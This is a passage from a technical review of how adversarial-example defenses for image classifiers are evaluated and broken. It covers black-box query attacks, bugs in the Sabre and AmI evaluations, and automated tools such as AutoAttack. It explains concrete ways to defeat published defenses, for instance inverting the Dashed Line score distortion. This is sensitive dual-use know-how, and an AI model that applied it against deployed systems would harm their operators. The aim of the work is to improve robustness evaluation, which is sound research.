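as Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, show in an appendix. Averaging over a neighbourhood wider than the jumps removes them and leaves the overall trend. The attacker controls the width of that neighbourhood through h.

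### Random search

Random search proposes a change, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the loss improves, so it doesn't need to estimate a gradient. Square Attack, the best-known version, picks a random square in the image and shifts each colour channel inside it to the edge of the L∞ budget. The squares start large and shrink as the attack proceeds.

Large squares work well because neighbouring pixels tend to affect a convolutional network in similar ways. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests on undefended models, Square Attack succeeded on every image, with an average of 115 queries on CIFAR-10 and 74 on ImageNet, where NES needed 1,406. Square Attack only compares the losses of two images, so it doesn't matter how the loss behaves between them. However, it can stall if the scores are so coarse that a useful change to the image doesn't alter them.

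### Attacks that use only the label

If the attacker sees only the model's predicted labels, most small changes to an image don't change the output. Decision-based attacks therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies, often far from the original, and bring it closer while keeping it misclassified.

Boundary Attack takes a small random step that keeps it at about the same distance from the original image, then a small step towards the original. If the model still misclassifies the result, the attack continues from there. Otherwise, it tries another random step. It adjusts its step sizes based on how often these attempts succeed.

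HopSkipJump gets more information from each position:

1. It uses a binary search between the current image and the original to find a point x̃ on the boundary between right and wrong answers.
2. It queries the model at m random points x̃ + huⱼ and records φⱼ = +1 for each wrong answer and −1 for each right one.
3. It averages φⱼuⱼ, which approximates the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region.
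4. It steps in that direction and returns to the first step, which usually brings the boundary point closer to the original.

The estimate has to be made near the boundary, because elsewhere nearly all the labels would be the same. (The Brendel-Bethge attack also follows the boundary, but it uses gradients.)

Decision-based attacks are useful against complicated detectors because they need only a yes-or-no test of success. The attacker can use the written success condition as that test. The starting image must also meet the condition, so a natural choice is a benign image from another class that the detector accepts.

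According to Dashtbani and colleagues, decision-based attacks need thousands of queries per image, compared with dozens for the best score-based attacks. An evaluator can often run that many. Tramèr and colleagues say that decision-based attacks can do as well as gradient-based ones if run until they converge.

### Why a separately trained copy is a weak substitute

Another way to avoid a defense's gradients is to train a second network, attack it with PGD, and try the resulting images on the defense. This transfer attack needs no queries to the defense during the search. The paper on k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, describes transfer from an independently trained copy as the strongest attack without access to the model.

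Tramèr and colleagues disagree because networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights can differ greatly in their inner layers, so a perturbation often has to be much larger to fool both. They estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such attacks therefore can't refute a claim of robust accuracy below roughly 50 percent, and the claims for k-Winners-Take-All were 13.1 percent with ordinary training and 50.0 percent with adversarial training.

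Transfer works well if the attacker can turn the defense into a nearly identical model that is easier to attack. Removing CrossMax from the noisy ensemble produced such a model because the weights stayed the same, whereas a model trained from scratch shares only the defense's design.

### k-Winners-Take-All

An ordinary network usually sets negative outputs to zero and keeps the rest. This defense instead applies the following function to each layer's outputs v:

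$$\phi_k(v)_j = \begin{cases} v_j & \text{if } v_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } v \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With k = 2, a layer that computes (0.90, 0.50, 0.49, 0.10) passes on (0.90, 0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.51, the layer passes on (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0) instead. The next layer receives a very different input, and the difference can grow from layer to layer. The version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked keeps a tenth of each layer's outputs.

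The loss jumped several times within a perturbation of 0.1 percent of the pixel range, while the attack was allowed perturbations of up to 8/255, or about 3 percent.

The defense's original evaluation ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without repetitions, and included no score-based or decision-based attacks. Two of the attacks minimized L2 distance, although the claim was about L∞ robustness. Accuracy should have been much higher under those two than under proper L∞ attacks, but the difference was often only a few points, which suggests that the L∞ attacks were weak.

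Tramèr and colleagues took 100 steps and, at each one, averaged the results of 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255 per value. This attack reduced the adversarially trained version to the 0.16 percent accuracy given earlier, and the ordinarily trained version from 13.1 percent to zero. It required about two million evaluations per image, which is practical for someone who has the model but not for someone who pays for every query.

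Their paper is ambiguous about what they averaged. The text proposes estimating the gradient from finite differences, but the printed formula averages gradients at noisy points:

$$g(x) = \frac{2}{\sigma M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[\nabla_x L(x+\delta_j) + \nabla_x L(x-\delta_j)\big]$$

Averaging gradients and estimating them with finite differences are different attacks. If the loss consisted only of flat plateaus and jumps, every gradient in this sum would be zero, while finite differences would still detect the jumps. The plateaus of k-Winners-Take-All aren't perfectly flat, so averaging gradients might also work. The 1/σ in front of the sum belongs in a finite-difference estimate and has no purpose in an average of gradients. This suggests a misprint but doesn't prove it, so anyone reproducing the result should check the released code before relying on either version.

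*Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, describes the 2020 attack as finite differences but names its own implementation after EOT, which averages gradients. The tutorial attacked five images at 8/255. A standard PGD implementation fooled the model on none of them, and a PGD that returned the best image it found, instead of the last one, fooled it on two. Smoothing over 300 samples per step raised this to four.

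Five images are too few to measure accuracy reliably, but it makes sense that saving the best image helps on such a loss, because the next step can easily undo a success. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the PGD implementations in four widely used attack libraries returned the last image.

### When random scores mislead the search

Random noise can hide the small differences between outputs that these attacks rely on. If noise changes the loss by 0.5 and a good step changes it by 0.1, a single comparison is little better than guessing.

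Dashtbani and colleagues built a defense on this effect. For each query, Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the logits by a new random number, for example between 0.5 and 1,000. The predicted class stays the same, but the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest appears to change a thousandfold. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of Square Attack, limited to 10,000 queries, from 100 to 43 percent.

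The successful attacks took only 92 queries on average, so attacks mostly succeeded early or not at all. One likely reason is that the attack compares each new image with the smallest lead recorded so far. After a query with an unusually small factor, almost every later image looks worse, and the attack rejects it. Querying the current image again at each step would prevent one small factor from blocking the rest of the search, though individual comparisons would still be noisy.

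Dashtbani and colleagues report an adaptive attack against their defense that averages several queries per image. With ten queries per image, it succeeded on 42.5 percent of images for the widest range of factors and 55.5 percent for factors between 0.5 and 10. Averaging works poorly against this defense because even the mean of ten factors between 0.5 and 1,000 typically varies by about 18 percent, enough to hide many useful steps.

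The threat model gives the attacker the scaled logits, so the attacker could use a better loss, the difference of logits ratio, which scaling doesn't affect. If the first class is correct, logits of 5, 3 and 1 give −2/4 = −0.5, and logits of 50, 30 and 10 give −20/40, which is the same. This loss would cancel the random scaling factor with a single query, so the reported success rates don't show how well the defense would do against an attack designed for it.

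### Reversing direction

Other defenses distort the scores without randomness. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, adjusts the logits so that the reported lead often moves in the opposite direction from the true one. In its linear version, with the default interval length of 6, a true lead of 4 appears as 2 and a true lead of 2 appears as 4. An attack that lowers the reported lead therefore often increases the true one.

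An attacker who knows this can maximize the reported lead instead. To counter this, a sine-shaped version of AAA makes the reported lead move sometimes with the true lead and sometimes against it. In 2026, two groups published nearly the same attack on this version. The attack minimizes the reported lead until it stops making progress, then maximizes it until it stops again, and keeps alternating.

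Dashtbani and colleagues call their version the Pendulum attack. On CIFAR-10, it raised Square Attack's success rate against the sine version of the defense from 45.8 to 81.4 percent, but the average number of queries per success also rose, from 115 to 2,946. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) attacked an ImageNet model that used the same defense and reduced its accuracy from 61.7 to 41.5 percent.

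### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues then designed a defense that is meant to mislead attackers in both directions. It divides the range of possible leads into intervals of length τ and each interval into many narrow bands, which alternate between two formulas. With τ = 6 and their other default settings, a true lead L between 0 and 6 appears as either

$$1.8 + 0.7L \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1.8 - 0.3L$$

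depending on its band. Here are four true leads and what the attacker sees:

| True lead | Reported lead |
|---|---|
| 4.9 | 5.23 |
| 4.0 | 0.60 |
| 3.0 | 3.90 |
| 2.3 | 1.11 |

An attack that minimizes the reported lead moves from the first image to the second, then rejects the third and fourth even though both are closer to misclassification.

Fu and colleagues prove that an ordinary search is very unlikely to escape such traps if each step changes the true lead only slightly. For example, the chance of success is at most 0.05 percent if the search starts with a lead of at least 6, each step changes it by less than 0.5, and the two formulas are equally likely. Square Attack can take larger steps, and it succeeded on over a quarter of the images for one model.

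They also tested modified versions of Square Attack, with a limit of 2,500 queries. One reverses direction, and another uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse image in order to escape a trap. These are the accuracies of a WideResNet-50 on ImageNet, in percent:

| Attack | Undefended | AAA, sine | AAA, linear | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6 | 52.4 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
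| Reversing direction | 5.9 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 71.9 |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1 | 55.9 | 61.9 | 60.9 |

Fu and colleagues' simulated annealing attack left even the undefended model at 58.1 percent, so it is too weak to establish a worst case. Their conclusion that their defense has the best worst case, at 60.9 percent, relies on that attack.

The formulas also allow a much simpler attack. The first always gives at least 1.8 and the second at most 1.8, so an attacker can tell from the reported lead which formula the defense used. A reported lead of 0.60 must come from the second, and (1.8 − 0.60)/0.3 gives the true lead of 4.0. Higher intervals work the same way after subtracting a multiple of 6. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the attacker knows the settings and can undo the distortion, then run ordinary Square Attack on the true leads. Square Attack reduced the undefended model to 1.6 percent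 accuracy, and it would use exactly the same losses here. None of the attacks in Fu and colleagues' evaluation undid the distortion.

### Gradient confusion

Javeri and colleagues distort the scores differently. Their defense uses the classifier's own gradients to choose probabilities whose apparent gradient points as far as possible from the true one. It keeps the predicted class the same and limits the total change to the probabilities. This adds about 15 percent to classification time.

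With a limit of 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, gradient confusion lowered the success rate of Square Attack in L∞ from 99.4 to 30.7 percent. The attack's success rate was 43.4 percent against AAA and 47.3 percent against Random Logit Scaling. On an ImageNet vision transformer, Square Attack succeeded on 33.8 percent of images against gradient confusion and on 26.7 percent against AAA.

Javeri and colleagues argue that averaging can't remove a distortion that is the same every time. They tested two adaptive attacks on the transformer:

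| Defense | Averaging ten queries | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.9 percent | 40.5 percent |
| Random Logit Scaling | 36.2 percent | 23.6 percent |
| Gradient confusion | 24.0 percent | 30.1 percent |

They take the higher figure in each row as the worst case, which ranks gradient confusion first. But unmodified Square Attack had already reached 33.8 percent against it. They don't state the norm for the adaptive tests, but if it was also L∞, both adaptive attacks did worse than the attack they were meant to improve. Averaging was bound to waste queries, because the defense isn't random and ten identical queries return the same answer. The query limit also hindered the Pendulum attack, whose successes in the earlier CIFAR-10 test took almost three times as many queries on average.

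The measured distortion also seems modest. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on CIFAR-10, the apparent gradient was on average 25 to 28 degrees away from the direction it would have had without the defense. A small step at an angle of 28 degrees to the best direction still makes 88 percent of the progress of a perfect step. The angles were larger on ImageNet, often near 50 degrees, which would reduce the progress to 64 percent. Distortion of this size would slow an attacker who follows the apparent gradient but wouldn't reverse their progress.

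### What a query defense can claim

Random Logit Scaling, Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion all preserve the predicted label. Decision-based attacks such as Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump therefore work as well as they would without the defense, and a white-box attacker can skip the added step and use the classifier's own gradients. Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. both say that their defenses don't address decision-based attacks. At most, these defenses make attacks take more effort for someone who depends on the scores.

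That can still matter if the service limits queries. An attacker who has to switch from scores to labels may need thousands of queries instead of dozens, and some defenses detect the long series of similar images that such attacks send. Fu and colleagues note that these detectors force attackers to use fewer queries, even if choosing each one takes more computation. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy at several query limits and the result of a decision-based attack. If the claim covers white-box attackers, the evaluator should run the attack on a local copy without the query monitor, because a white-box attacker can do the same.

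## Finding bugs in the defense and in its evaluation

An attack can also fail because of a bug in the defense's code or in the evaluation's. One misplaced line can make a useless defense look strong, and fixing it may be enough to break the defense. Carlini and colleagues warn that such bugs are hard to catch, because an attack that fails due to a bug looks just like one that fails against a robust model.

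| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Someone cut off or replaced a gradient by mistake | The gradient is zero, or PGD does no better than random noise |
| Unstable arithmetic | Losses become infinite or undefined, or results change with higher precision |
| Faulty attack code | The attack also does badly on an undefended model |
| The attacked model lacks a preprocessor | Images fool the attacked model but not the full defense |
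| Faulty baseline | A well-known method scores far from its established accuracy |
| The code differs from the paper | Nobody can reproduce the published numbers |

### Impossible results

The first check requires only the published numbers. Suppose a paper reports accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every test image into the same plain grey one. The classifier has to give that image a single label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10 percent of the time.

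*(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) applies this argument to Sabre, a defense accepted at a leading security conference. The Sabre paper reported over 60 percent accuracy on handwritten digits at a budget of 0.5. A paper at the previous year's conference reported that attacks succeeded only about 30 percent of the time at a budget of 2.5, although a budget of 1 is enough to replace any image with any other.

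A detector can avoid the 10 percent limit by rejecting the grey image, but at a budget of 1 the attacker can still defeat it by submitting a clean image from another class that the detector accepts.

Sabre's paper also reported 83 percent accuracy without an attack and 94 percent under attack. An unchanged image is always within the attack's budget, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, except slightly by chance if the defense is random. The proposers replied that Sabre had removed noise from the inputs. Carlini answered that, if so, an attack that returned every image unchanged would be stronger than the attacks in their paper.

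Other results are suspicious because a weaker attack does better than a stronger one. Carlini and colleagues expect an attack with many steps to beat one with a single step, and a larger perturbation budget never to help the defense. They also note that the median L2 distance from a handwritten digit to the nearest image of a different digit is less than 9, so no defense can plausibly claim that the median perturbation needed to fool it is larger than that.

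These signs reveal that something is wrong but not where. An evaluator can then inspect the rest in roughly this order:

1. Compare the baselines with the best established results for the same methods.
2. Run the attack on an undefended model, where it should succeed almost every time.
3. Compute the gradient for a few images. It should be finite and nonzero, and it should agree with small measured changes in the loss.
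4. Pass the same images through the attacked model and the full defense, with the random seed fixed. The outputs should match, except where the attack deliberately uses a stand-in.
5. Read the lines that handle gradients, rounding, the projection and the choice of the returned image, and compare them with the paper.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* also recommends checking gradients on a small random sample before running the whole attack, because the full run would be wasted if the gradients were useless.

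### Floating-point failures

Some formulas are correct on paper but fail in floating-point arithmetic. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of log(exp(y)), which should return y. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(y) becomes infinite when y is above about 89 and zero when y is below about −104, so the logarithm can't recover y. The ensemble based on error-correcting codes contained such a step.

This kind of failure can appear just as an attack succeeds. Suppose the correct class's logit is 110 below the highest one, so its softmax probability rounds to zero. If the code then takes the logarithm of that probability in a separate step, the loss becomes infinite and the gradient is undefined. Depending on the library, the next step either leaves the image unchanged or fills it with undefined values. Any comparison with an undefined number is false, so code that keeps an image only if its loss is higher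 than before will discard an image with undefined values. A function that computes the cross-entropy directly from the logits avoids the problem.

Rounding can also affect the image itself. In 16-bit arithmetic, which an evaluator might use to save memory, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. With a budget ε of 8/255, a PGD step of ε/200 is only about 0.00016, so adding it to a pixel value of 0.75 gives 0.75 again, and the attack can run for a thousand steps without changing that pixel.

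A simple test for all of these is to repeat the attack on a few images in 64-bit arithmetic. If accuracy falls, rounding errors were weakening the original attack.

### Sabre

Sabre filters the frequencies in an image to remove adversarial noise and then passes the reconstructed image to a classifier. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found a faulty baseline in Sabre's evaluation as well as the impossible results. The Sabre paper reported about 30 percent robust accuracy for adversarial training on handwritten digits, but a correct implementation gets over 90 percent. This error made Sabre look like a large improvement over adversarial training.

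Sabre's own evaluation reported high robustness because it used the unnecessary BPDA wrapper mentioned earlier, which replaced the correct gradient of a differentiable filter with a wrong one.

BPDA with the identity function can fail completely against a filter that replaces two pixels with their average. Suppose the classifier's gradient at the filtered image is (3, −1). Both filtered pixels equal the average, so the loss rises by 3 − 1 = 2 for each unit the average rises, and the correct step raises both original pixels. BPDA instead raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount, so the average stays the same and the attack makes no progress however long it runs.

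Carlini removed the wrapper, which meant editing a single line, and Sabre's accuracy fell to 0 percent. (On handwritten digits he puts it at below 5 percent.) The proposers then changed the defense, and he broke each new version in turn:

| Version | What spoiled the gradient | Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA around a differentiable filter | Remove the wrapper | 0 percent |
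| First revision | A rounding function whose gradient pointed the wrong way | Put BPDA around the rounding | Below baseline |
| Second revision | A step that made the inputs discrete, with zero gradient | Skip that step during the attack | 0 percent |
| Third revision | A gradient that led the attack away from errors | Reverse the direction of each step | 4 percent |

The first two breaks required opposite changes. BPDA was wrong for the filter, which had a good gradient, and right for the rounding, which didn't. A smooth version of rounding can easily have a misleading gradient. Take the made-up function

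$$r(x) = x - \frac{\sin(2\pi x)}{\pi}$$

It equals 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, as rounding should. But its slope at both points is −1, so if an attacker wants a brighter output from a black pixel, the gradient points toward making the pixel darker.

The rounding also affected the two datasets differently. The code that Carlini prints chooses the number of decimals from the perturbation budget. At 0.3, the usual budget for handwritten digits, it rounds to whole numbers, so every pixel becomes black or white. A black pixel that the attacker raises to 0.3 goes back to 0, and only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can be made to round to a different value. Most pixels in these images are nearly black or white, so the rounding can provide real protection.

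At 8/255, a common budget for CIFAR-10, the same line rounds to one decimal, which can enlarge a perturbation. If pixel values are spread evenly, the attacker can push about 63 percent of them across a rounding boundary, and rounding then changes each of those by 0.1, over three times the budget. This fits the proposers' reply to the second break, that their fix needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10.

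High accuracy on digits after the first revision would be poor evidence that Sabre's filter works. An evaluator would have to test rounding without the filter to see whether the filter added anything.

The third break uses the same method as ablation. The attack skips the discrete step, but the complete defense still classifies the result. The fourth break can be turned into a quick test for any suspicious defense by running PGD with its steps reversed. The reversed attack should be far weaker than the normal one if the gradient is sound, and about as weak as the normal one if the gradient is mostly noise. It does better only if the gradient is consistently wrong.

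### Attacking the wrong model

Leaving part of the defense out of the attack has the same effect as a bug, even when it is deliberate. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) examined a denoising network placed in front of an ImageNet classifier. The paper that proposed this defense described its attacks as white-box but tested only attackers unaware of the denoiser.

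The denoiser was differentiable and not random, so Athalye and Carlini could run ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0 percent at 4/255, and targeted attacks always succeeded. They broke a second defense, Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then removes noise. They used BPDA for the replacement step. Accuracy again fell to zero, and targeted attacks succeeded 97 percent of the time, counting only images that got the target label in nine runs out of ten as successes.

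Such an omission can also go unnoticed in code, for example if the attack library receives the inner classifier instead of the object that contains the whole defense. *Indicators of Attack Failure* flags every image that fools the attacked model but not the real, fully defended one. A large number of such images suggests that the two models differ in a way that matters.

### Attacks Meet Interpretability

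Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), a defense for face-recognition networks, led to a dispute about which version of its code an attack had defeated. AmI makes a copy of the network in which it strengthens neurons linked to features that people recognize, such as eyes and noses, and weakens others. It rejects an image if the original network and the copy identify the face as different people.

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) reports that AmI's developers said they had meant a budget of 0.01, although their paper stated no threat model. Carlini made high-confidence adversarial examples for the original network alone, each with a random wrong target, and retried until both copies gave the same wrong answer. The attack worked on every image, with a median of 25 attempts. AmI therefore detected none of the final adversarial examples, although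 it rejected 9.9 percent of clean images.

The original paper reported detection rates of 90 percent or more against some attacks, and both results can be right. If each attempt on a typical image has the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts means a chance of about 3 percent per attempt. AmI might therefore reject about 97 percent of attempts and still fail to protect any image. Carlini's attacker can run the detector privately and submit only the image that passes, so a white-box claim should be based on how many images the attacker eventually succeeds on, rather than how many attempts are rejected.

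Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, later tried to reproduce the results of both the defense and the attack on it. With the released code, AmI caught 19 percent of one kind of patch attack, where the AmI paper had reported 97 percent. The difference came from β, a number that controls how much the code strengthens neurons. The AmI paper never defined β, and the code set it to 60. To match the published results, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz had to choose a different value for each attack, between 8 and 19, which a defender can't do without knowing the attack in advance. They also found that results varied with the operating system and the software framework.

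They then set β to 5, and AmI caught all of the images that had evaded it at β = 60. They concluded that AmI is still effective against Carlini's attack. But the attack had chosen those images by testing them at β = 60, and nobody had rerun it at β = 5. An attacker facing the new setting would repeat the search and keep images that evade AmI at that setting.

Qian Ma and colleagues also don't report how many clean images AmI rejects at this setting. That number matters because a detector that rejected everything would catch every attack. In the code they print, an activation of 10 (in the code's units) is multiplied by 1.30 when β is 60 and by 2.01 when β is 5. Stronger changes to the second network may make it disagree with the first on clean images too.

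Their findings further undermine the original evaluation, since its numbers depended on a setting the paper didn't explain. The findings leave open whether some fixed value of β gives useful protection.

### What a bug fix proves

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann et al., 2022) compares a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. An error in a proof doesn't make the theorem false, but it removes the reason to believe it. The paper argues that critics of a defense should likewise be able to stop once they find an error in its evaluation. Until someone presents a sound evaluation, we should assume the defense isn't robust.

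How much fixing a bug proves depends on which code contained it. If the bug was in the attack, and the corrected attack finds images within the perturbation budget that fool the unchanged defense, then the defense as built is not robust. Sabre's original version and the CVPR denoiser both failed in this way. Explaining the idea behind these defenses can't change that result, because anyone can check it by running the images through the model.

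If the bug was in the defense, the attack has beaten a faulty version, and the intended version remains untested. For example, the detector that counts gradient steps takes them without the usual sign function, and the standard version might have been harder to beat. Supporters of the defense therefore have a reason to run a new evaluation, but they can't keep the old accuracy figure, because it also came from the faulty version.

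Breaking one implementation of a defense is not enough to refute the idea behind it. The case against the idea is stronger if the corrected attack reduces accuracy to that of an undefended model, if the attack does not rely on a detail that the proposers could easily change, and if other versions of the defense fail for the same reason.

Sabre's history meets much of this standard. Every version had something that made the gradient unreliable, and a very small change to the attack removed most or all of the apparent robustness. That is good evidence that these fixes hid adversarial examples from the attack instead of removing them, but it isn't evidence against every defense that filters frequencies. Reviving the idea would require showing a benefit over the same classifier without the filter, using an attack whose gradients are known to work.

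### Bugs in the attacker's code

Most mistakes in attack code weaken the attack, which makes the defense look stronger than it is. Standard tools can contain these mistakes, as can code written for one paper. *AttackBench* (2024) compares gradient-based attacks by "optimality", or how close each comes to the best known results across all budgets, and reports library errors that kept some attacks from running properly. A later summary of that work, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), covers 102 attacks. One attack had an optimality of 90.9 percent on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26 percent in another. Other implementations crashed at the start or handled class labels incorrectly.

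An evaluator who used only the weaker implementation of an attack could overestimate a defense's robustness even if they did everything else correctly. Running the same attack from two libraries on a few dozen images is a quick way to check for this problem.

Zimmermann and colleagues propose a more direct test, which plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it. For a classifier with an ordinary final layer, it works as follows:

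1. Take a clean image and sample random points well inside its perturbation budget, and others exactly at the limit.
2. Keep all the layers of the defense except the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that it puts the clean image and the inner points in one class and the points at the limit in the other.
4. If it separates them perfectly, run the original attack on this new classifier, starting from the clean image.

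Every point at the limit is now an adversarial example, so robustness can't explain a failed attack. The evaluator also tries about as many random perturbations as the attack makes queries. If random search succeeds as often as the attack, the test was too easy to show much.

The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses. Zimmermann and colleagues found serious problems in the evaluations of the other two and broke those defenses too. One evaluation found the planted example only 4 percent of the time. After they froze the network's layers properly during the attack and increased PGD from 20 steps to 75, it found the example every time.

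A defense that uses a detector needs two versions of the test. In the first, the planted example gets past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might succeed here by luck, so in the second version the goal is reversed, and the attack must find an adversarial example that the detector rejects. An attack that properly accounts for the detector should succeed at both. Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, because the modified classifier may be easier to attack than the original.

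Bugs can also make an attack look stronger than it is. In the first attack on the noisy ensemble of inner layers, for example, the perturbation budget was measured incorrectly. A separate script can check how far the saved images are from the originals, whether their pixel values are in the valid range, and what the defense outputs for them.

### Disclosure and changing code

Attackers usually contact a defense's developers before publishing so that the developers can look for mistakes on either side. Tramèr and colleagues did this for all thirteen of their cases and offered to share the adversarial images, so the developers could confirm a break without running the attack code. They knew of no deployed system that relied on these defenses. If one had, they would have had to give its operators time to respond.

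Sabre's proposers answered the first break by saying that the code they had released was incomplete. Their new version contained the rounding step, which they said the paper didn't mention because it wasn't fundamental to the method and a conference paper has limited space. Carlini replies that if the step isn't needed, the defense should have survived without it, and if it is needed, the paper should have described it.

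After the second break, he emailed the proposers six times in six weeks to ask for the next fix, then asked the conference's program chairs for help, without success. He published in early May 2024. The new code arrived in late May. It changed about 300 lines, and the paper again didn't describe the changes. Another version followed in early June.

When proposers release corrected code, a reader can no longer tell which version of the defense the published accuracy belongs to. Releasing corrections is still reasonable, since research software may well take several attempts to clean up. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues asked researchers to release the exact code and trained model behind their results, along with a short script that runs the whole defense on one input.

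When a defense's code keeps changing, the evaluator should record exactly which version each attack targets and ask the proposers which version produced the paper's numbers. A successful attack on that version remains valid even if the code changes later. Each later version that changes how the defense classifies images is a new defense. Its proposers should describe the addition, measure its contribution and run a new adaptive attack, because adversarial examples made for the old version can't test the new one. The evaluator can agree to examine one revision before publishing if it arrives by a set date, and can add results for later revisions to the public record, as Carlini did.

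## How far tailoring can be automated

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen of the defenses they studied. This is a good argument against relying on one fixed attack, but it doesn't rule out a program that chooses its strategy after examining the defense, and researchers have since built such programs. Two of the four people who made the claim, Carlini and Tramèr, later helped write a benchmark to measure how well AI agents can do this work.

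Automated attacks differ in how much they adapt to the defense. AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defense. A tool from 2021 searches over combinations of known tactics. Newer systems let a language-model agent write and run its own attack code. In 2026, such agents produced attack algorithms that beat more than 30 published ones, though on a narrower task than breaking an unfamiliar defense from scratch.

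### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack because even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could end up with a poor evaluation. They wanted a test that nobody has to tune. It consists of four attacks:

| Attack | How it works | Fixed settings |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD that sets its own step size | 100 steps |
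| APGD with the difference of logits ratio | The same, aimed at one wrong class at a time | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a given wrong class | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | Random search using only the scores | 5,000 queries |

APGD starts with a very large step, 2ε, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved then. After each halving, it continues from the best image so far. This automates some of the tuning that Tramèr and colleagues did by hand against Ensemble Diversity.

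APGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, for which a constant step size of 2ε happened to work best.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They still call AutoAttack a "minimal test" for new defenses, not the ultimate attack.

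AutoAttack can't adapt to unusual features of a defense. It reduced the adversarially trained version of k-Winners-Take-All to 19 percent accuracy, while the attack that smoothed the loss reduced it to less than 1 percent. It also greatly overestimated the robustness of the noisy ensemble of inner layers. Five of the thirteen defenses from 2020 included a detector, and AutoAttack has no loss for evading one.

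A defender could stop all four attacks in AutoAttack without making the model more robust. Random noise in the model's scores would hinder Square Attack, and a rounding step would leave the other three without a gradient. An attacker who knew about both would use BPDA to handle the rounding and would average over the noise.

Adding more fixed attacks probably wouldn't help much. When *AttackBench* compared gradient-based attacks under the same limit on computation, only a few outperformed the rest.

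### Searching over known tactics

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, noticed that hand-made adaptive attacks reuse many of the same building blocks. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches for a combination that works against a given defense. It needs the code that runs at test time, but not the training data or the training method. These are the parts it can vary:

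| Part of the attack | Options |
|---|---|
| Changes to the network | Remove a layer, or apply BPDA to it with the identity function or a small trained network as the stand-in |
| Loss | Targeted or untargeted, computed from logits or probabilities, with several formulas, including one that matches the logits of a benign image |
| Attack algorithm | Eight attacks, including PGD, Carlini-Wagner, NES and Square Attack, with their settings, restarts, time limits and averaging over random draws |

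The number of combinations is far too large to try them all, so the search goes in stages:

1. Try every possible change to the network with one default attack, APGD with cross-entropy, and keep the version that produces the best adversarial examples.
2. Test many combinations of attack, loss and settings on a small sample of images. A statistical model of the results so far suggests which settings to try next.
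3. Keep the best quarter of these attacks, double the number of images and test again. Repeat until one attack is left.
4. Set aside the images that this attack breaks, and search for another attack on the rest.

The third stage saves a lot of computation. Suppose the tool starts with 64 attacks on 100 images, then tests the best 16 on 200 images and the best 4 on 400. It attacks 11,200 images in total, compared with 25,600 if it tested all 64 attacks on 400 images.

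As with ablation, the altered network only produces candidates, and each one still has to fool the original defense. The library also keeps old attacks that stronger ones have replaced. Keeping them helped against one detector, which missed a weaker attack's adversarial examples because the attack was weak.

Yao and colleagues tested the tool on 24 defenses. For ten of them, it produced 3.0 to 50.8 percent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. For the other 14, it was about as strong as AutoAttack or slightly stronger.

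The search space covers some tactics from the hand-designed 2020 attacks well but omits others. It includes logit matching and the removal of layers such as the sigmoid in the ensemble with error-correcting codes.

The tool has no equivalent of the attack on the generative classifier's label term, because that attack required someone to notice that this term mattered most. It also lacks the search along a line between two images and the two-stage loss used against the asymmetrically trained detectors. CrossMax would also be a problem, because the tool can remove a layer only if its input and output have the same dimensions, and CrossMax merges several sets of scores into one.

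Yao and colleagues accept this limit. They say their tool automates much of the trial and error but not necessarily the whole process, and they rely on experts to invent new attacks and add them to the library.

### Agents that write attack algorithms

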